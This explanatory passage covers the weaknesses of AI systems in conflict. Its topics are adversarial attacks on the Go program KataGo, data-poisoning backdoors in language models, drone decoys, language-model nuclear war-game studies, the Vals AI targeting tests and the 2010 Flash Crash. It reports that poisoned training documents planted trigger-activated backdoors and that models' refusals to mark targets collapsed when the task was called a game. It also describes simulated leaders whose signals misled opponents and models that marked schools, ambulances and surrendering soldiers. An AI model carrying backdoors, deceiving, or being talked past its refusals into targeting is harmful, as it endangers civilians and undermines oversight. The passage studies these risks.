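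Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it up to stronger ones as it began to win.

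A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that used no search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version.

They repeated the training against the protected program and found a second weakness. The new adversary coaxes KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. This also works on KataGo without the passing rule:

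| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps, but at 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure also comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 58% and 84%.

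The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one type of position. For most of the game KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on that estimate would get almost no warning.

The researchers traced part of the error to a late stage of the network's processing, where ring-shaped groups produce different activity from nearly identical groups that have a gap. It is less clear why the network learned this mistake. One plausible reason is self-play, because a program that trains against copies of itself won't learn to avoid a trap if none of the copies set it.

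People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage. Shin had studied the program for months, and said he could not be sure of beating it consistently with that advantage.

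Wang and colleagues believed that nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, despite years of public use. But in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu (posting as lightvector) dated the discovery of the problem with ring-shaped groups to about 2020 or 2021. If both are right, specialists knew of the fault for a year or more before anyone turned it into a reliable way to win. A state that dismisses a known fault in its AI as a curiosity similarly risks an enemy learning to exploit it.

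### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version using only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

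*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. It estimates that KataGo plays better than any human from about 64 visits, so KataGo plays at superhuman strength in all the games in the table below. The 27% result comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Type of new attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
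|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 | Gift of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on trap positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same version | Ring, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same version | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
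| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers used different amounts of computing power for each attack, so the rows are not a ranking of defences. The May 2024 version had more defensive training than the December one, but it also faced a new attacker.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack does not involve rings. Training it took 6% of the computing that went into the KataGo version it beat.

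For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo won most games against every attacker it had trained against. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions still learned to make a ring that worked, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the final KataGo. The defence had some effect, since this attacker's success almost disappeared at a search level of 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round attacker, trained with 26% of the final KataGo's computing, remained effective at much higher levels of search.

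KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which breaks down on large groups. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. The new program reached the level of top professionals but could still be beaten with the ring, so the older design cannot be the only cause. Self-play remains a leading possible cause, though the researchers did not test another way of training.

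These results are discouraging because Go ought to be an easy case. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs are much better than people. A novice can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation. However, a Go attacker can play against a copy of the program it is attacking for months, which an enemy may be unable to do with a classified system.

### Poisoned training data

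An opponent can also interfere before a system exists by planting misleading material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. If the planted material makes a model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase (the trigger) appears, the result is called a backdoor.

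Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an impractical amount for large models. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

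One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words and word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

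Gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, they planted a more harmful backdoor while fine-tuning existing models, a later and much smaller stage of training. The models learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

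The study does not show that 250 documents could corrupt current commercial models, many of which are far larger than those tested. The researchers also did not check whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into the training data.

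Later work has partly answered whether backdoors survive further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into AI agents. The agents still took a harmful action when the trigger appeared. With the more effective kind of trigger, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of test requests in the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 93% in the largest (4 billion). Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

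Those figures come from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, down to 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Even at that level, the largest model sometimes took the harmful action. This is early evidence that a small amount of poison can have a serious effect, but it comes from a single training run of a small model.

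Clean training sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after a further stage of clean training on preferred answers. This backdoor was planted at a later stage of training than the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so both findings can be right. Developers cannot assume that routine training has removed a backdoor, and testing for one is difficult without knowing the trigger.

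### Jamming, decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones by live video, and both armies jam the radio link that carries the video as well as the satellite signals used for navigation. Jamming cuts off information that the pilot or the drone needs, but it does not exploit a flaw in an AI model.

By 2025 both sides had two common ways to counter radio jamming. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and may snag. Others carry machine-vision software that keeps following a target the pilot has selected, even if the link fails during the final approach. This software gives the defender a new reason to interfere with the camera's view, using smoke, nets, camouflage or dummy vehicles.

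Decoys increase the number of drones an attacker needs. If there are three convincing dummies for every real vehicle, and each drone picks a target at random, the attacker needs four drones on average to hit one vehicle. But if a pilot selects the target before the software takes over, the dummies have to fool the pilot as well.

The evidence that camouflage can fool the software itself is weaker. Russian crews put car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and an American military official suggested in 2024 that this was meant to confuse image-matching software. Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers at several Russian air bases in June 2025, but the attack was a poor test of such camouflage because people piloted the drones remotely. Ukraine's security service said that software took over only when a drone lost its signal.

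Soldiers and manufacturers often say that a countermeasure works for a few weeks or months before the other side finds a way around it. These estimates are impressions, not measurements, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in them. Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army publishes how often its guidance software follows a decoy or loses a camouflaged target, so outsiders cannot tell whether machine vision in Ukraine is as fragile as laboratory image classifiers. The Go experiments make it reasonable to expect weaknesses, but they do not show how often a drone would fail.

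### When a weakness is worth more than the system

In a 2018 white paper for the defence community, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, warned that an enemy who can take control of one drone or automated gun may be able to take control of all those that share its code. This common-mode failure is one reason a single weakness could outweigh years of good service.

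If an enemy exploits a system's weakness even once, and the extra loss exceeds the total benefit the system has provided, its owner would have been better off without it. For example, an air-defence program that saves the equivalent of $1 million a day for three years provides a total benefit of about $1.1 billion. If an enemy blinds it on the first night of a war and destroys $3 billion worth of aircraft as a result, the loss more than cancels that benefit.

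The comparison works only if *L* counts the losses that the older equipment would have prevented. If the older equipment would have lost the same aircraft, the new system did no additional harm. *L* therefore grows when a state scraps its older equipment or lets its crews forget how to work without the new system.

When an AI system fails matters more than how often it fails on average. KataGo's developers trained it to resist the original ring attack within months of seeing it, which suggests that an exploit loses much of its value once the victim can study it, so an enemy has reason to save a good one for a decisive day. By this reasoning, a flaw in drone software that both armies test in combat every week is a limited danger, because the owner soon learns about it. A flaw is more likely to become a strategic vulnerability in a missile-warning or air-defence system that goes years before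 its first real attack.

The enemy also needs confidence that the exploit will work. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary only against KataGo, then tested it on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but few commanders would start a war relying on an exploit that works so rarely. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, at least until the enemy captures a copy or builds a close imitation. Poisoning a model's training data is even less certain to work, because the attacker may never learn whether the planted documents reached the right model.

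### Varied models, fallbacks and retraining

Using several different models makes an enemy's work harder, as the low success rates of attacks on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest. But the models may still share weaknesses. People have used the ring trap to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, and Tseng and colleagues' new network design was also vulnerable. Separate teams built the programs, but they used similar methods of self-play. A ministry that buys from three suppliers may therefore get three systems with the same weakness. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as radar and cameras, should give better protection, because one disguise is less likely to fool both.

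The passing rule is the most successful defence in the Go experiments. It stopped the first attack completely and weakened KataGo only slightly, since the protected version won about 46% of its games against the unprotected one. A simple rule like this can block a disastrous action whatever the neural network recommends. But somebody has to know which action to forbid, and the passing rule gave no protection against the ring attack.

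A person can catch some of what the rules miss. Even an ordinary Go player, once told about the ring, could warn KataGo's operator in time. A state's equivalent is a crew that has practised the task without the software and has the authority to overrule it. The Patriot crews in 2003 lacked the training and information to do this, and some weapons leave too little time for a person to intervene.

Retraining works against an attack that stays the same, but an enemy can look for new ones. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, yet an attacker needs only one that works. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, describes the same cycle in defences for image classifiers, where each new defence countered a known attack and researchers then found a way around it. Tseng and colleagues think that training against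 a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Until then, retraining mainly makes attacks harder, which can still be worthwhile if it also delays the enemy in finding the next weakness.

Before accepting a system, a defence ministry could measure the cost of attacking it by giving an independent team a copy and a fixed budget, and recording how much the team spends to make the system fail reliably. The team should train new attackers after the supplier has finished its defences, because every defended version of KataGo looked safe against the attacks its trainers already knew.

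EFF went further and advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy can influence the input, and to concentrate on uses such as logistics, equipment diagnosis and defensive cybersecurity. This would remove much of the danger, but it would also rule out the vision software that lets a drone keep flying through jamming. An army under attack is unlikely to give up that software just because the enemy might later make better decoys.

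## Experiments with language models and people in simulated crises

Nobody can repeat a real nuclear crisis to test whether an AI adviser makes war more likely, and incidents such as the Minab strike are too few and too secret to give reliable rates. So researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, asked them to find targets in pictures, and measured how readily people follow a machine's advice. These experiments produce plenty of data, but good and bad moves are harder to tell apart than in Go because a crisis has no agreed score.

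### Models as national leaders in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments. The researchers used five language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a raw version of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose actions from a list that ranged from diplomatic messages to invasion and nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three starting situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

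All five models tended to escalate, even when the simulation began in peace, and often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The simulated countries also built up their arms against each other. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the raw version of GPT-4 was the most likely to launch them. OpenAI had not trained this version to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Its explanation for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it." A defence ministry would be unlikely to deploy a raw model, so the milder escalation by the four models with this training matters more.

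The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a two-move war game about a US-China crisis, and OpenAI models, including GPT-4, simulated the same teams. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

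The number and aggressiveness of the simulated actions also changed depending on whether the researchers had a model first write out a discussion between the players or simply state what the team would do. The discussions were poor imitations of real ones because the imaginary players hardly responded to one another. The players' backgrounds and preferences made little difference, even when the researchers described them as pacifists or sociopaths. A government could not get a range of opinions by asking a model of that generation to play several advisers.

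### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and much longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a stronger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike.

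In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The program gave each model a record of the opponent's past behaviour, in which older events faded except for major betrayals. With a small probability, it also replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced was told about it.

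The available actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each step a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only verbal descriptions. The important thresholds were nuclear signalling such as alerts (125), the use of tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield (450), and threats of strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland (850).

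Payne reports how often each model crossed these thresholds as percentages. Each model appeared 14 times, if both sides of its game against itself count, so the percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
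| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The study's best-known figure is 95%. In Payne's paper, this is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) likewise describes threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) instead reported that all the models repeatedly used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations. That overstates the case for GPT-5.2, which used them in nine of its 14 appearances. Nuclear use was still very common, as the counts in the table imply that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 16 or more of the 21 games.

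The models never used any of the ladder's eight conciliatory steps, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after only 18% of those that crossed the tactical threshold.

### Deadlines, deception and accidents

Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight when there was a deadline. The median of the highest step it reached on the ladder rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead in territory on turn 11, and in its written assessment it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and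 won.

If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all six came in games with a deadline. The deadline is therefore a plausible cause, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. A fairer test would run every scenario with and without a deadline. Even without such a test, the result is a reason not to certify a model as cautious on the basis of its behavior in tests without time pressure.

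Payne measured deception by comparing each model's signals with its actions. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves. In the middle of the escalation ladder, between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time, and above 500, 60% of the time. Gemini's signals matched its actions only about half the time overall. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted mostly with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign just before the deadline.

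It is harder to say whether the models planned any of this, though a gap between a signal and an action misleads an opponent either way. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built up trust in order to exploit it, and quotes passages in which the models weigh the value of seeming unpredictable. But the models' written reasons may or may not reflect what determined their choices, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2's last-minute attack was intentional. Written reasons that expressed caution also did not always accompany cautious actions. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn.

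The simulated accidents most closely resemble inadvertent escalation. At least one occurred in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. It had chosen steps 950 and 725, and the program raised both to 1,000. It had described the second attack as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater." A government that escalates so close to all-out war leaves itself no room for a malfunction. The opponent could not know that the final escalation was accidental, and a side that had suffered an accident sometimes tried to exploit the fearsome reputation it gained.

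### From the games to a real crisis

Some of the aggression came from the instructions. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly following its assigned role when it wrote, as that leader, that its unpredictability was a useful tool. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models' arguments for acting before it passed are weak support for the theory that rising powers take such risks.

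Prompts may be able to lower aggression as well as raise it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple changes to an earlier war game that substantially reduced escalation without retraining the model. The paper concludes that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not fixed, but it offers less reassurance about use in government, because a safeguard that depends on the wording of a request can fail when a hurried officer words it differently.

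The models also faced no real consequences, though the same is true of players in human war games, who know that nobody will die. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted by Common Dreams, suggested that the problem may go beyond a lack of emotion, because the models may not understand stakes as people do. Payne had no human players for comparison, and real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, so the rates in his games should not be read as forecasts.

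In Payne's simulations, a single model on each side assessed the situation, made the prediction and took the decision, without advisers. The models produced three times as many words as President Kennedy's committee did in 43 hours of talks about the missiles in Cuba in October 1962, but the committee's members disagreed with one another. In a government, officers and ministers with different information and interests would consider a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Some might reject it, though a group that relies on the same model could also share its mistakes.

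Twenty-one games are a small sample, and each pair of models played only six. Some support comes from an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which tested models in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, an earlier Gemini model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and Claude was flexible. The models played similarly in the nuclear games, except that OpenAI's model became much more aggressive under a deadline.

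Small changes in how a scenario is presented can produce large changes in a model's advice. This finding is the most likely to apply outside the laboratory, since researchers found it with different models and in different games. The harm would depend on the person who receives the advice. Computer Weekly pointed out that Payne's study did not examine automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much.

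### Finding targets in drone and satellite pictures

Armed forces are more likely to give a language model a narrow task than command of a country. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested whether 14 of them would help find targets. In the three tasks described in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), the models marked targets in drone pictures, searched a battlefield for people while seeing the results of the strikes that followed, and marked targets in satellite photographs of Minab. Vals did not ask them to decide on a strike, which they usually refuse to do.

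To make the drone pictures, the researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and used an image model to make the scenes look real, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to a plain request, compared with 79% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

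These percentages measure the models' willingness to mark targets. A response that marked an ambulance counted the same as one that marked a tank, and Vals says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy. Some responses were plainly wrong. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes one scene in which Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

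Refusals were easy to overcome. When the researchers said the task was a game, GPT-6 Astra's compliance rate rose from 6% to 92%, and the rate for Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 rose from 36% to 82%. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied at once and almost all did when told it was a game. The companies also run separate filters that block some requests about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but no filter blocked any request in this test.

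In the battlefield search, a model reported whether people were visible at each location. If it reported people, it then received a picture of the same place after a strike. Most models continued after seeing casualties. At one such point, Kimi's written reasoning included "Must not overthink safety." CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), a Russian report, states that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after a few steps but continued to the end when told it was a game. Making the pictures look like game graphics cut Opus 5.5's refusals from about 90% to 20%.

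### The Minab school in the test

For the third task, Vals used public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, which show the wall between the school and the military compound. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that a response counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a marked point fell inside its outline. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), and in 23 of 32 when the researchers called the task a game. With so few trials, the true rate when the task was not called a game could plausibly lie between about 51% and 82%, so the one-trial difference is not meaningful.

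OpenAI's three models never marked the school on a plain request, but they mostly refused or returned empty lists, so this does not show that they recognised it. When told it was a game, they marked the school in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials. A refusal keeps a school off a target list, as a correct identification would, but it does not help an analyst who needs to know what the building is.

In the test, Opus 5.5 usually mistook the school for a military building, even in photographs taken after the wall and the playground were built, although Albergotti's sources had claimed that AI would be unlikely to make that mistake. Better pictures alone would not have guaranteed a correct answer from a language model, though a model that could also search a public map might have done better. The result is not evidence that Claude chose the school in February, because the military used a different version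 in a different system.

Behaviour also varied greatly between versions of the same model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of the satellite trials, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. Jaff and Ozerov link Claude's change to a new January 2026 document on how it should behave, which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but Anthropic presumably changed much else in Claude's training. Changes this large make Payne's results a poor guide to later models from the same companies, and a ministry that tests one version would have to test the next one too.

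Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. It also said that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, agreed on this point in March. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that the limits of language models were one reason the Pentagon was not using them to power such weapons. Language models are also still too slow to guide a drone in flight. Vals is more worried about non-state armed groups, which may accept a slow and inaccurate system.

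Testing a model alone cannot show how it would perform in a headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the whole system, including the data, the screens, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A careful analyst might quickly delete a box that the model had wrongly drawn around a school, but might miss it when there are thousands of boxes to check.

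### People who take a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI program and could change it, while a control group received no advice. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in development.

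The task resembles the one the Patriot crews faced in 2003, and the paper cites the RAF inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The task can reveal automation bias and also the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Someone who makes this mistake rejects a program's correct advice because it comes from a machine, so a crew prone to it may ignore a real missile.

Horowitz and Kahn measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience using it. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the program's advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected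 whether they changed their answers.

A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it removes people's initial suspicion without teaching them how the system fails. Many users of the Pentagon's internal AI platform probably know about as much as such a course would teach. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo may have been one of them, though this is not in the public accounts. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not test training, so the effect of a course remains a guess.

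Most participants were civilians, and nobody would die because of a wrong answer. Higher stakes might make people more careful, as research on algorithm aversion suggests, but fear and a short deadline might make them grateful for a definite answer. The advice in the experiment was also a simple label, whereas a language model can add several fluent paragraphs of reasons. Many more people have also used a language model since 2023. The curve may keep its general shape despite these differences, but there is little reason to expect its peak at the same level of knowledge.

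### Which fears are well founded

If Horowitz is right that a secure second-strike capability makes dangerous uses of AI less likely, the fear that capable AI will by itself drive every nuclear power towards automated war is overstated. The fear is more justified where leaders believe they could lose their nuclear weapons within minutes.

In Payne's tournament, the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war came from Gemini, by the fourth turn of the scenario about the fear of a first strike. A single game proves little, but the result is consistent with an older worry that human leaders may also attack early because they expect to be attacked.

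Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because the leaders making the threat are less able to back down. A weak state could therefore automate its retaliation to frighten a stronger rival. This would deter an attack only as long as the system never raised a false alarm, as Soviet satellites did in 1983.

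Zhao expects military planners to rely more on AI when time is very short. In the experiments, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline, and a hurried officer has less chance to notice such a change. Governments can reduce this time pressure without changing any model by maintaining submarines and mobile launchers that would survive a first attack, which give leaders time to wait for a second source of evidence.

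## Automated trading: the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital

Financial exchanges can give people time to think by halting trading for everyone. In May 2010, American share prices had one of their fastest falls ever and began to recover just after a five-second trading halt. Two years later, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes before staff could stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

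The two programs at the centre of these events followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Less is known about the other firms' programs, because trading firms keep them secret. The cases are still relevant to AI because much of the harm came from speed and from programs reacting to one another, and learning systems can cause harm in the same ways.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous on May 6, 2010, because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading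 Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), treats this sale as the trigger of the Flash Crash.

The company left the selling to a program, which was set each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, when it used both people and programs and took price and time into account. On 6 May the program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

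High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon wanted to resell them, but other buyers were scarce, so they sold them to each other. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trades counted as trading volume, so the program sold faster.

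Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, according to the joint report as excerpted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

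Some individual shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash*. Dealers had entered prices like one cent as placeholders, and automatic sell orders reached them once the real offers to buy had run out. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier price.

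The broad market fell 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, to a low 9–10% below the day's opening level. The Dow Jones index's loss of about 1,000 points includes the decline earlier in the day.

### How the order sped itself up

A program that sells a fixed share of recent volume also reacts to the trading it causes. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. If the program sells a share *s* of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells leads to *m* trades in total, the volume in minute *t* is

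*V*ₜ = 10,000 + *m* × *s* × *V*ₜ₋₁

If nobody resells the contracts, *m* is 1. The more often fast traders pass them on, the higher *m* becomes. With *s* at 9%, the program's sales develop like this:

| Trades per contract sold (*m*) | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Sold in minute 7 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | 900 | 1,867 | 1,930 | 40 minutes |
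| 15 | 900 | 8,959 | 18,443 | 8 minutes |

In the first two rows, sales level off. In the third row, they grow every minute until the order is complete, because *m* × *s* is greater than 1. At a 9% rate, the threshold is about 11 trades per contract sold, and at 3% it would be about 33. A cap on sales per minute, or a rule to stop selling once the price had dropped by a set amount, would have broken the loop at any value of *m*.

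The example leaves out other causes of rising volume in a falling market, such as selling by frightened investors. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute on average, so its sales sped up less than in the third row.

### What caused the crash?

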